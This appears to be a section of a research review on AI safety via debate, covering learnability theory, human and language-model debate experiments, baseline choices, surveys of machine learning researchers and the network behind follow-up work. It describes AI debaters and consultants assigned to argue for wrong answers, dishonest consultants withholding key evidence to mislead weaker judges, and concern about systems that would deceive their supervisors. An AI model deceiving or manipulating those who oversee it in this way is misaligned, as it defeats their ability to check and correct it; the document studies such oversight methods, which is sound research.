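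A more basic objection is that debate is meant to be a training method, yet most of the theory assumes that the debaters already know how the judge decides. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, modelled debaters who have to learn this from successive verdicts and never see the correct answers. The researchers, most of them at the Vector Institute and Canadian universities, constructed cases in which opposing debaters never learn to answer correctly, while cooperating debaters learn after a fixed number of mistakes. Competition, the main idea of the 2018 proposal, can therefore sometimes prevent learning, although this doesn't show that cooperation is better in general.

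*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that earlier proofs about debate define the correct answer as whatever the human judge decides, so the judge can't be wrong. Lechner and colleagues allowed k of the verdicts to be wrong. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct answer after each attempt, k wrong labels need cause only slightly more than k mistakes in the long run. In debate, k wrong verdicts can cause a multiple of k mistakes, and that multiple can be arbitrarily large, depending on the problem. A judge who is rarely wrong may therefore train a system that is wrong much more often.

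## Experiments on whether debate helps a weaker judge

A theorem about debate assumes something about the judge, and only experiments can show whether real judges fit the assumption. Irving and colleagues asked for such experiments in the 2018 debate paper. No AI system could then argue well in ordinary language, so they suggested that people play both the debaters and the judge. In their cat-or-dog game, two debaters see a photograph that the judge can't see, and one must lie about which animal it shows. They argue in words, draw rectangles to show where things are, and may each reveal a single pixel. The team built a website for the game and found in informal play that the honest debater usually won, but they left proper experiments for later.

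Debate is meant for judges who are less capable than the debaters, but in 2018 most AI systems were less capable than people. In the game, Irving and colleagues therefore gave the debaters information that the judge lacked, so that an advantage in knowledge stood in for an advantage in reasoning. Most later experiments did the same, and much of the disagreement between later results concerns whether this is a fair substitute.

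### A call for social scientists

Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell repeated the request at length in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), published in the online journal Distill. They thought debate could amplify a judge's weaknesses as easily as strengths. Debate would lead to better answers if the judge drops a bias once someone points it out, but worse ones if the judge likes to hear the bias confirmed. They suspected that debate helps only judges above some threshold of ability, and they didn't know whether people are above it. Machine learning researchers weren't trained to find out, but social scientists could run debates in which every participant is human, since these involve no machine learning.

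Irving and Askell also list the requirements for a good test. The experimenters have to know the right answer without the judge knowing it. The wrong answer has to be plausible, the full case for the right one has to be too long to present, and the judge needs a few facts to check. Debaters mustn't reveal that they are lying, for instance by taking longer to write.

Their own trials showed how easily the design can go wrong. In a debate on theoretical computer science, a layperson picked the liar because of a misunderstanding about the question that the honest debater never noticed. They let judges ask questions throughout the next debate, and every judge identified the honest debater. They also wrote that a negative result "would be important", because an early failure leaves time to try something else.

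OpenAI intended to do some of this work itself, and Irving and Askell announced that it was hiring social scientists. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano reported on debates held at OpenAI about simple but counterintuitive physics questions, mostly from the book *Thinking Physics*. Obfuscated arguments turned up in these debates. Outside OpenAI, the people who responded were mainly language-processing researchers, whom Quanta Magazine describes as a small subset of computer scientists and linguists.

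In an early related experiment in 2019, Ethan Perez and co-authors trained programs to pick the sentences in a passage that would best convince a question-answering model of a given answer. They found that the chosen sentences swayed people too. The programs chose evidence, as debaters do, but didn't respond to each other's arguments.

### Two null results

Tests in which people argued both sides for a human judge reached academic workshops in 2022, four years after the debate proposal. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. The researchers paid 14 experienced writers to argue for either the right answer or a tempting wrong one, and to support each argument with up to three quotations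 from the story. A writer earned 50 cents when a judge chose a wrong answer the writer had defended and 10 cents when a judge chose a right one, because the wrong answers were harder to defend.

The main experiment used 194 online workers as judges. They had 90 seconds with each story, which was not enough time to read it. Three different people judged each question under each condition. The figures below cover only the questions whose wrong option had tempted both hurried and careful readers, about half of the total.

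| What the judge could see for 90 seconds | Accuracy |
|---|---:|
| The story | 68.0% |
| The story, with quotations for both answers | 73.3% |
| The story, with quotations and arguments for both answers | 71.7% |

The order was the same over all the questions, with judges doing best when given quotations without arguments and worst when given the story alone. In a survey afterwards, 21 of 91 workers said they had ignored the arguments, some from the start and others after finding them misleading.

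Parrish and colleagues suspected that the arguments hadn't helped because they didn't address each other. For *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), they hired writers to rebut the existing arguments. They chose the 16 best judges from a pilot group of 32, gave them up to five minutes for each judgment, and let them abstain.

The rebuttals didn't help either. When the scoring gave judges little reason to abstain, those who saw arguments and rebuttals were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%, compared with 74.8% and 17.5% for judges who saw only the story and quotations. When the scoring penalized mistakes more heavily, judges abstained more often, and the error rates were almost equal, at 13.3% with arguments and 13.7% without. Excluding abstentions, arguments had no statistically significant effect on accuracy.

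These are good null results for a narrow question. The writers had picked the quotations to support their arguments, so the comparison group already had part of what a debater contributes, and the quotations did seem to help. The prose around them added nothing for a judge who could also search the story. The exchange also stopped after one rebuttal, and the judge couldn't ask questions. This made it fairly different from the game that Irving and colleagues had described, in which a debater keeps pressing until the disagreement is small enough to check.

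### Trained debaters and a hidden story

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, kept the QuALITY questions but hid the stories from the judge. They recruited 19 people, including 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team, who took turns as debaters and judges. Each debater defended an assigned answer and could quote up to 250 characters of the story per turn. The judge asked questions, stated a probability for each answer after every round, and decided when to stop. The judge's score was

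score = log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the final probability on the right answer and t is the number of extra rounds the judge requested. A judge who stops immediately at 50% scores −1. One who asks for two more rounds and finishes at 90% scores about −0.25.

The comparison condition, *consultancy*, was new, and most later studies adopted some form of it. The judge questions a single expert, who defends an answer chosen at random and is therefore wrong half the time. The judge knows which answer the expert is defending but not whether it is right. Michael and colleagues meant consultancy to represent a worst case of RLHF, in which a person rates the output of one system that may be misleading.

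| Setting | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average judge score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Debate between people | 154 | 84% | −0.89 |
| Human consultant | 96 | 74% | −1.24 |
| Debate between copies of GPT-4 | 87 | 78% | −1.20 |
| GPT-4 as consultant | 76 | 80% | −1.16 |

Debate between people was the only setting in which the average judge scored above −1, the score for guessing and stopping at once. Its ten-point advantage over human consultants was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04). With samples of this size, the margin of error is about as large as the gain, so the true benefit could be close to zero or close to 20 points. The researchers also didn't run the conditions side by side. Debates began in February 2023, but they developed consultancy only in June, by which time the group of debaters had changed.

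The analysis of mistakes is more informative than the headline comparison. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, a dishonest consultant had kept the key evidence from them. In debates, an opponent could bring that evidence up, and the most common fault, present in 46% of the mistakes, was that the honest debater failed to use good evidence from the story. Michael and colleagues argued that more skilful experts would make the consultancy problem worse and the debate problem better. Their argument is plausible, but more skill would also help the dishonest debater, and they acknowledged that the debaters in their experiment might have missed the best dishonest strategies.

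GPT-4 fits this account because it was bad at deceiving judges. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer, but only 74% of the time when it defended the right one. It also repeated quotations it had already given. A second debater added little because there was little deception to expose.

Michael and colleagues gave three reasons why their result differed from those of Parrish's team. Their judges couldn't skim the story, could question the debaters, and could prolong the debate, so a dishonest debater always had to expect another challenge. These reasons are sensible, but the study changed all three conditions together, so its data can't show which one mattered.

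### Language models as debaters and judges

Better language models soon made it possible to run thousands of debates. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) again used QuALITY stories that the judges could not see. Stronger models debated, and either weaker models or people judged. With debate, model judges were 76% accurate and human judges 88%. Without any help, model judges were 48% accurate and human judges 60%.

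Khan and colleagues also made the debaters more persuasive, without using the correct answers, and found that judges became more accurate. More persuasive consultants made judges less accurate. Michael and colleagues had predicted this pattern from their error analysis. The debate result bears on the 2018 claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, because if lying were easier, better debaters should have misled the judge more often.

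Kenton, Siegel and colleagues then extended the experiments beyond reading comprehension in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). They used only models as judges, which let them add mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images. Debate again beat a consultant that was wrong half the time. But its advantage was smaller on tasks where the judge could see the whole problem, and on those tasks it wasn't reliably better than letting the judge answer alone.

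Kenton and colleagues also tried "open" versions, in which the consultant or one of the debaters chooses which answer to defend. Judges followed that choice less often in debate than in consultancy. When the choice was right, they were slightly less accurate in debate, because the opponent gave them reasons to doubt a correct answer. Whether an opponent improves accuracy overall therefore depends on how often the chosen answer is wrong.

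The debate paper proposed debate as a way to train AI systems, but these experiments mostly tested it as a way to present arguments. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen and colleagues trained a model to win debates against copies of itself. On reading comprehension questions, model judges became more accurate as the debaters improved. Training a consultant to persuade the judge didn't have that effect.

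Arnesen and colleagues built stronger forms of consultancy to find out where the benefit came from. In one, the judge scores a consultant's case for each answer separately, and the answer with the higher score wins. In another, called double consultancy, the judge reads both cases together but sees no replies, so any remaining advantage for debate must come from the debaters' refutations of each other. Judges were more accurate with debate than with any other method.

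### A missing text or a missing skill

When the judge can't see the story, a debater can win by quoting the decisive sentence, which the judge needs no unusual skill to understand. But someone supervising a highly capable AI system may have every relevant document and still be unable to follow the reasoning. Success with hidden stories could therefore be evidence that debate is good for finding quotations, but much weaker evidence that it helps people check work beyond their ability.

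*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested the harder case, in which judges saw the whole problem and the proposed answer, and were weaker only in that they could solve fewer such problems themselves. The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning with coloured grids. In debate, one model proposed an answer and argued for it, a critic said whether it agreed and why, and the judge ruled the answer correct or incorrect. Consultancy was the same without the critic.

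Nobody in this design had to defend an answer they thought was wrong. The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to correct and incorrect answers, so a judge who approves everything does badly.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Gain from adding the critic, in points |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 |
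| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 |

Of the five changes, only the three large gains are statistically significant. The first gain fell to 7.3 points when the judge was given a simpler prompt, and Elasky and colleagues regarded that figure as the safer estimate. The benefit came mostly from catching bad answers. In the three pairings with large gains, the critic reduced the judge's rate of approving wrong answers by 7 to 10 points.

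Elasky and colleagues attributed the split to whether two conditions held. The critic has to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge has to check the criticism instead of repeating it. Neither condition held in the gpt-oss pairing. Among the correct verdicts they reviewed, the judge had done its own checking in 67–82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. A critic that leads the judge to check less could do harm. But with only five pairings, and both conditions failing in the same two, the data can't separate the effects of the two conditions from each other or from the effect of the models' general ability.

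The same experiments raise a problem for the theory of debate. Removing the rebuttals, so that the judge saw only the answer and the critic's opening statement, made no measurable difference. In the 2018 paper's analogy with complexity theory, an answer and one objection make a two-move game, and debate gets its power from much longer games. So far, the evidence from these tasks supports a single round of criticism. Longer exchanges might still help during training, but Elasky and colleagues didn't test that.

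Human judges may also use debate differently from models. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) tested human and model judges, before and after a debate, on ten scientific and technological discoveries that take expert knowledge to understand. People became more accurate, while the model judges made no comparable gains in most settings. In one version of the experiment, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%.

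The title is stronger than those two models' results justify. GPT-5.2's improvement was statistically significant, but Claude Sonnet 4's decline was not (p = 0.068). Both models also started at about 85%, which left them little room to improve.

### How the baseline changes the gain

Published gains from debate range from nothing to more than 30 percentage points, largely because studies compare debate with different things. In the study by Michael and colleagues, judges of human debates were right 84% of the time. Before the debate they had almost no idea of the answer, so an unaided judge would be right about 50% of the time. Debate therefore added 34 points compared with no help, and ten compared with help from human consultants.

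The figure for consultants is itself an average of two very different situations. Dishonest consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time, which leaves 60% accuracy. If half the consultants were honest, judges must have been right about 88% of the time with those, since the average of 60 and 88 is 74. For any share h of honest consultants, the expected accuracy is

accuracy = 0.88h + 0.60(1 − h) = 0.60 + 0.28h

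| What the judge has instead of debate | Judge accuracy | Apparent gain from debate |
|---|---:|---:|
| No help | 50% | 34 points |
| A consultant who is right half the time | 74% | 10 points |
| A consultant who is right three quarters of the time | 81% | 3 points |
| A consultant who is always right | 88% | −4 points |

Debate and consultancy break even when consultants are right about 86% of the time. This assumes judges would treat every consultant the same way. A judge who knew the consultant was usually right would presumably be more trusting, which would put the break-even point below 86%.

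No row of the table suits every purpose. A consultant who is wrong half the time is less reliable than an assistant that mostly gives good answers, but more reliable than a system that would deceive its supervisor whenever it could. The debate paper was concerned with deceptive systems, so Michael and colleagues had a good reason to use such a consultant. But a reader who sees only "debate beats consultancy" may not realise that the researchers made the consultant lie in half the sessions. The results of Elasky and colleagues are valuable partly because their consultants always defended their own answers, and a critic still helped in three of five pairings.

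*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) shows the same effect in judgments about COVID-19. Participants recruited online, who held either mainstream or sceptical views about the disease, judged factual claims before and after hearing from AI systems. Among those with mainstream views, debate raised accuracy from 64.2% to 71.1%, and consultancy lowered it from 63.4% to 55.9%. The reported advantage for debate is 15.2 points, but debate raised accuracy by only 6.9 points. About half of the advantage comes from consultancy making participants less accurate.

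This study also comes closest to testing a worry in the 2018 paper, that people may believe whatever they want to hear. Its judges already had opinions about COVID-19, unlike Michael's judges, who had none about the science fiction stories. Debate was more accurate than consultancy both for judges who already accepted the scientific consensus and for those who didn't. But its advantage was larger among those who accepted it, and the worry applies mainly to those who didn't.

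### Who answered the null results

The experiments were slow to start. The first paper by Parrish's team appeared nearly four years after the debate proposal, and the positive result with human debaters came five and a half years after the proposal. Weak language models explain only part of the delay, because the experiments that Irving and Askell described needed no models. Cost and difficulty explain some of the rest. Michael and colleagues used paid debaters and purpose-built software, and needed almost a year to get from pilot sessions to final results.

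Researchers did publish negative results, but at workshops. The single-turn study by Parrish and colleagues appeared in the proceedings of a language-processing workshop in Dublin, and their two-turn study was a poster at a NeurIPS workshop on machine learning safety. Both titles state the negative finding. The positive paper by Khan and colleagues received a talk and a Best Paper award at ICML. A researcher who followed only the main conferences would therefore have seen debate reported as a success. Three papers are too few to show that reviewers preferred positive results, however, and Khan's team also had a more ambitious experiment.

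The replies to the null results were specific and came quickly, but largely from the same people. Samuel Bowman co-wrote both null papers and two later papers with positive results, the study with human debaters and the paper by Khan and colleagues. Perez co-wrote the single-turn null paper and Khan's. The positive results are somewhat more credible because these researchers had already shown that they would publish a failure. But the exchange was mostly one group improving its own design, so it is only weak evidence of wider interest.

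There are fewer independent checks. In *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate*, Anthony Fleming, a participant in a course on AI alignment, reported reproducing the main finding of Khan and colleagues with very little computing power and without making the models more persuasive. Fleming published the replication on the Effective Altruism Forum, which is popular with the safety community. Elasky and colleagues came closer to an outside test, with new tasks, new models and a fairer baseline. They didn't try to fully reconcile the older results, because differences in protocol, task and judge made direct comparison difficult.

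Some of the original questions have had little attention. Irving and Askell hoped to find or train "superjudges", by analogy with the amateur "superforecasters" who predict world events better than many professionals. The study with human debaters suggests that such people may exist. Its two best judges were right in all 36 of the debates they judged between them, and the better half of the judges were right at least 90% of the time. The 2018 paper also proposed experiments on moral questions, where the judge is biased and there may be no agreed answer to score against. Reading comprehension, programming and disputed facts are much easier to study because they have answer keys.

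## What surveys say machine learning researchers know and read

Unlike reference lists, surveys can give a rough idea of whether researchers who never cite the 2018 papers have heard of them, because surveys also reach people who have published nothing on the subject. The available surveys of machine learning researchers did not ask about the three papers, but they did ask about the surrounding field, including some of its terms and introductory texts.

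### Who knows the term

The most direct evidence comes from Field (2025), *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction). Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS authors, and received 111 responses. About two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry, and 9% were AI safety researchers, most of them from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey.

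Respondents rated their knowledge of eight terms on a five-point scale, from "never heard of it" to "know it well". The table gives the share who said they had never heard of each term or had only heard of it, the two lowest ratings.

| Term | Subject | Academics | All respondents |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Coherent extrapolated volition | AI safety | 80% | 77% |
| Instrumental convergence | AI safety | 70% | 63% |
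| Scalable oversight | AI safety | 63% | 58% |
| Markov random fields | Machine learning | 44% | 41% |
| AI alignment problem | AI safety | 30% | 33% |
| Empirical risk minimization | Machine learning | 26% | 43% |
| Logistic regression | Machine learning | 0% | 2% |
| Machine learning algorithms | Machine learning | 0% | 0% |

Instrumental convergence is the tendency of agents with different goals to pursue the same subgoals, such as self-preservation. Coherent extrapolated volition is a proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed.

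Field put scalable oversight in the same difficulty category as empirical risk minimization, which means choosing the model with the smallest average error on the training data. Among academics, 63% were unfamiliar with scalable oversight and 26% with empirical risk minimization. Markov random fields, a way of describing dependencies between variables, were also better known than scalable oversight, even though Field classed them as highly specialised. But the comparison favoured the machine learning terms, because Field took them from Stanford courses and took the safety terms from two literature reviews, including the survey by Ji and colleagues that explains amplification, recursive reward modeling and debate.

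Only 23% of all respondents knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, and another 19% knew a little about it, while 47% knew the alignment problem well or fairly well. Many researchers had therefore learned what the safety community worries about without learning the name of the research area that includes the 2018 proposals.

The question tests vocabulary, though, and someone can know a method without knowing its name. An academic who trains models with RLHF, or who has read about multi-agent debate, could truthfully answer "never heard of it". Respondents may also have claimed knowledge they didn't have, since nobody checked. Including an invented term on the list would have shown how many people do this.

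### The margin of error and the missing 90%

For a proportion p in a random sample of n people, the usual 95% margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

Field gives no exact number of academics, but the published career shares are consistent with 86 answers, 57 of them from academics. With 63% of 57 academics unfamiliar with the term, the margin of error is about 12.5 points, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 50% to 76%. If two thirds of all 111 respondents were academics, there were 74 of them, and the margin falls to 11 points. In either case, most academics in the population were probably unfamiliar with the term, but the size of that majority is uncertain.

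The formula assumes a random sample, and 90% of the people Field emailed didn't answer. Suppose academics responded at the same 10% rate as everyone else, and a share x of those who didn't respond were unfamiliar with scalable oversight. The true share is then

0.10 × 63% + 0.90 × x

If the share among people who didn't respond is 80%, the true share is 78%, and if it is 40%, the true share is 42%. Nonresponse could therefore shift the result more than chance could. People already interested in AI safety seem more likely to take a 15-minute survey about it, in which case 63% is too low. Field acknowledged this possibility. Such response rates are normal for surveys of AI researchers, so a larger survey could have the same problem.

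### Unfamiliar or unconvinced

Field suggested that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the literature than from disagreement with it. Among respondents who knew scalable oversight at least fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. If Field is right, better publicity for papers like the three from 2018 might have won over many academics.

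The first group contained about 26 people, so 15% is about four of them. The survey also included at least eight safety researchers, who have professional reasons both to know the term and to worry. They could make up nearly a third of that group. People's views of the risks may also affect whether they know the term, rather than the reverse, since those who find the risks implausible have little reason to read about them.

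Field's survey also tested whether a short text would change respondents' opinions about AI. Each respondent read one of four texts, chosen at random, and rated the same statements about AI before and after. One text was by Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and textbook author, and another was a news article that didn't mention catastrophic risk. Respondents found Russell's text the most convincing, but none of the four clearly changed their opinions. This result doesn't support the idea that sceptics mainly lack information, though a few minutes of reading is a weak test and only 87 people reached the final part of the survey.

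### What conference authors liked to read

*What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (Gates, 2022) reports a pilot study in which Gates and Collin Burns showed eight introductions to AI safety to 28 researchers, randomly selected from authors at the 2021 NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR conferences. The researchers rated each introduction from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

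The favourite was a series of blog posts by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, about how larger models develop new kinds of behaviour. It was followed by a talk by Gates on what researchers think about AI risk and an essay for language-processing researchers by Samuel Bowman, who also worked on several of the debate experiments. Pieces by John Schulman and Stuart Russell came next. Paul Christiano's 2019 talk "Current work in AI Alignment" was sixth, ahead of an article by Ajeya Cotra and a talk by Joe Carlsmith.

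Of the material covered in these studies, Christiano's talk is the closest to the 2018 papers, since he co-wrote two of them and the talk surveys the same field. Its low ranking is weak evidence about the papers, because a talk for a general audience lacks the theorems and experiments that a machine learning researcher might look for in "AI safety via debate". The middle of the ranking is also imprecise, since Gates grouped Christiano with Cotra, Schulman and Russell on informativeness.

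In their written comments, the conference authors repeatedly asked to hear from AI researchers, and for realism instead of speculation and empirical evidence. They disliked philosophical approaches and an emphasis on existential risk or fear. The 2018 papers would have met some of these demands, since machine learning researchers wrote them in technical language. They were weakest on evidence, with only small experiments or none.

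*What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* concludes that more material by machine learning researchers for their peers would be useful, including more published technical papers. The study can't establish that such papers would change anyone's mind. A commenter pointed out that an article with nothing to say about AI risk could have come first, and that Steinhardt's series spends little time on the subject. Readers may have liked the series because they had to accept so little. Another commenter suggested asking people how much each text had changed their minds. On the forum LessWrong, Gates accepted that the texts differed in content as well as presentation and that the study had no data on what readers thought afterwards.

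The same people also read all eight texts in a fixed order, so an early text could affect the ratings of later ones. They knew who had written each text. One commenter proposed swapping the authors' names, arguing that readers call an argument "speculative" when they don't recognise its author. Gates agreed that status probably mattered but didn't expect to have the money or access to test it.

### Support from people new to the subject

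Earlier in 2022, Gates had interviewed 97 machine learning researchers, nearly all chosen from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML. About 76% had heard of AI safety, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment. Reinforcement learning researchers were more likely than others to know about alignment, as one would expect if the reward modeling agenda had reached its intended readers. But the association was weak, and the analysis compared so many pairs of variables that some would be related by chance.

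The 41% is lower than the 67% of respondents in Field's later study who knew at least a little about the alignment problem. ChatGPT's release between the two studies probably explains some of the difference, though the samples and questions weren't the same.

Gates also presented interviewees with the argument that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. At some point in the conversation, 55 of them called the argument valid, including 30 who had not heard of AI alignment. So researchers could accept the field's central argument on first hearing, without having read any of its papers. Some of that agreement may have been polite, since Gates had just explained the argument in person and the count includes anyone who accepted it even briefly.

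Researchers who agreed with the arguments seldom went on to work on alignment. Gates asked some interviewees, mostly leaving out those who had rejected the arguments, whether they would do alignment research. Thirteen were potentially interested, and almost all said they would first need to learn more, or would need a more specific research question or some incentive. Others said they had different priorities or skills, or wanted to see examples of the problem in current systems. About five months later, 12 of the 82 people who answered a follow-up email said the interview had led them to do something new at work, but none of those 12 was among the 13 who had been potentially interested.

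Field's respondents were also more sympathetic to safety concerns than familiar with safety research. While 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 58% were unfamiliar with scalable oversight. If the same people answered both questions, at least 35% held that view and were unfamiliar with scalable oversight, because the two shares add up to 135%. Some of the concern was fairly mild, since 43% of respondents also agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated.

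### More safety research, broadly defined

Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) ran the best-timed survey, reported in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. In September and October 2019, less than a year after the reward modeling agenda appeared, they contacted 3,030 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2015 or 2018. Of the 524 who responded, 68% wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority. Only 3% said they were "not familiar at all" with it, and 15% said they were "very familiar", an answer meant for people who had worked on the topic.

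Zhang and colleagues defined "AI safety" as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend. Their examples included interpretability and resistance to adversarial inputs, which are data designed to fool a model. A researcher who had spent years studying misclassified photographs, with no interest in advanced AI, could give the top answer for familiarity and also want more money for the field. The survey's figures on familiarity and funding therefore don't measure how well respondents knew the safety community's own research, or whether they supported it.

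The wording also makes it hard to measure change. In a similar survey from 2016, 47% of respondents wanted safety to have a higher priority, or 49% according to Zhang and colleagues' later summary. That survey defined safety more narrowly, excluding research aimed mainly at making AI more capable and giving long-term existential risk as an example. Some of the rise of about 20 points may therefore come from the new definition.

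Zhang and colleagues did more than most to find out who hadn't answered their survey. They looked up 446 nonrespondents and found that respondents were more often academics (80% compared with 68%) and had lower h-indexes, a measure of a researcher's publications and citations. They saw no worrying bias overall. But public profiles don't show how much someone cares about AI safety, and a difference in that would matter most here.

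Later surveys produced the same finding about priorities. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers and found broad agreement that research on minimising AI's risks should have more priority. However, a researcher can hold that view without giving anything up or reading any of that research.

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked more than 4,000 researchers to name the one thing about AI that worried them most. Alignment and control made up 4.0% of the answers and existential risk 3.4%, compared with 10.6% for malicious use and 8.8% for misinformation. O'Donovan and colleagues presented this as a corrective to the safety community's focus on speculative risks. The result is compatible with the 68%, since people can want more research on a problem that isn't their greatest worry, but it suggests that few academics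 would look for the 2018 papers on their own.

Specialists in AI safety and security give scalable oversight high priority, although most of the academics in Field's survey hardly knew the term. Based on ratings by 53 of these specialists, *Expert Survey* (2025) recommends scalable oversight tools as one of three things for funders to support within two years.

No survey published in 2026 appears to have asked machine learning researchers in general about scalable oversight or what they have read on alignment. O'Donovan's team collected its answers in the summer of 2024 and reported no such question. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) is more recent, but its respondents already worked on AI safety or ethics. Field's 63%, from perhaps 57 academics, is still the closest thing to a measure of how many outsiders had not encountered the vocabulary of the 2018 proposals.

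## Who did the follow-up work, who funded it and where it appeared

Most researchers who did in-depth work on the 2018 proposals were at the same laboratories as the authors, had supervisors who were, or took money from the same funders. So the proposals may have spread more because the authors changed jobs, hired people and found money for others to continue the work than because strangers read the papers.

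### Fourteen follow-up papers

The papers in the table all tested, extended or tried to replace debate, amplification or recursive reward modeling. The last column gives any connection, evident from the author list, to the 2018 authors, the AI laboratories or the safety community.

| Year | Follow-up | First author's institution | Connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Kovařík and Carey | Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford | Both authors at a safety institute |
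| 2021 | Wu and colleagues | OpenAI | Christiano and Leike |
| 2022 | Parrish and colleagues, two papers | New York University | Samuel Bowman |
| 2023 | Michael and colleagues | New York University | Bowman, by then also at Anthropic |
| 2023, 2025 | Brown-Cohen and colleagues, two papers | Google DeepMind | Irving |
| 2024 | Khan and colleagues | University College London | Bowman and Perez, of Anthropic |
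| 2024 | *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* | Google DeepMind | DeepMind staff |
| 2024 | *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* | New York University | Michael and Rein, from the 2023 team |
| 2026 | Li and colleagues | University of Texas at Austin | Brown-Cohen, of Google DeepMind |
| 2026 | Chen and colleagues | MIT | None |
| 2026 | Holland and colleagues | CSIRO, Australia | None |
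| 2026 | *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* | Universities of Genoa and Buenos Aires | A safety group in Buenos Aires |

Thirteen of the fourteen papers are about debate. The exception is OpenAI's work on summarising books, which used amplification and recursive reward modeling.

Only three of the follow-up papers share an author with the 2018 papers, but all ten from before 2026 had authors at an AI laboratory, at a safety institute, or from Bowman's group at New York University (NYU). The two papers with no visible connection to any of these groups both appeared in 2026. The study of human and model judges has only one link, through a local safety group called BAISH. Its 17 authors list 14 institutions in Argentina, Italy, Spain and France, none of them a leading AI company.

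The fourteen papers aren't a random sample, and an author list doesn't show who paid for the work. Still, their order suggests that people close to the authors continued working on debate for years before researchers elsewhere started.

### From workshops to the main conferences

Papers on debate took about six years to reach the main machine learning conferences. The two workshop papers appeared in 2022. In 2024, ICML accepted the first theory paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues and the experiments by Khan and colleagues, and NeurIPS accepted *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. NeurIPS accepted a version of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* in 2026.

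These acceptances are fairly independent of safety funding. ICML and NeurIPS draw reviewers from across machine learning, and most have no ties to the safety teams. By 2024, enough of these reviewers considered debate a legitimate research topic that several papers were accepted. They may not have accepted the safety argument for it, since reviewers can approve a careful experiment without caring much about the question.

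The debate proposal appeared only as a preprint, but it led to follow-up work that conferences later published.

### New York University and Anthropic

Bowman's group did much of the early experimental work with human judges. In a December 2023 talk, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman described a single research agenda across NYU and Anthropic, the AI company that Dario Amodei founded with other former OpenAI staff. He credited the 2018 debate paper as the main source of the agenda's ideas. In 2022, Bowman had also published on scalable oversight with a large Anthropic team that included Amodei, who co-wrote both of OpenAI's 2018 proposals.

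The NYU researchers built the reading comprehension questions and ran the debates between people. At Anthropic, Ansh Radhakrishnan led experiments in training versions of the company's Claude 2 model to win debates. Training raised the debaters' Elo rating by about 100 points, so a trained debater should beat an untrained one about 64% of the time.

The acknowledgements of the 2023 study by Michael and colleagues show how small the circle of debate researchers was. Irving, Christiano and Beth Barnes, who had all worked on debate at OpenAI, commented on the draft. So did Akbir Khan, John Hughes and Dan Valentine, who published their own debate experiments a few months later. Open Philanthropy and Eric and Wendy Schmidt funded the study, and OpenAI provided free access to GPT-4. But the US National Science Foundation, an ordinary public funder of university research, also gave it two grants.

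The NYU group, however, made important changes to its sponsors' 2018 proposal. Irving and colleagues wanted judges to rule against any debater caught in a lie, while the NYU judges only had to estimate which answer was right, since honest people make mistakes too. Bowman also wanted judges to commit to an answer only after one side had made a fully satisfactory case. This method fails if even the simplest argument for the right answer is too complex for a person to follow. Bowman acknowledged that Irving and colleagues had designed debate for such questions. The NYU group, the largest academic programme on debate, therefore set aside the feature that makes debate powerful in theory.

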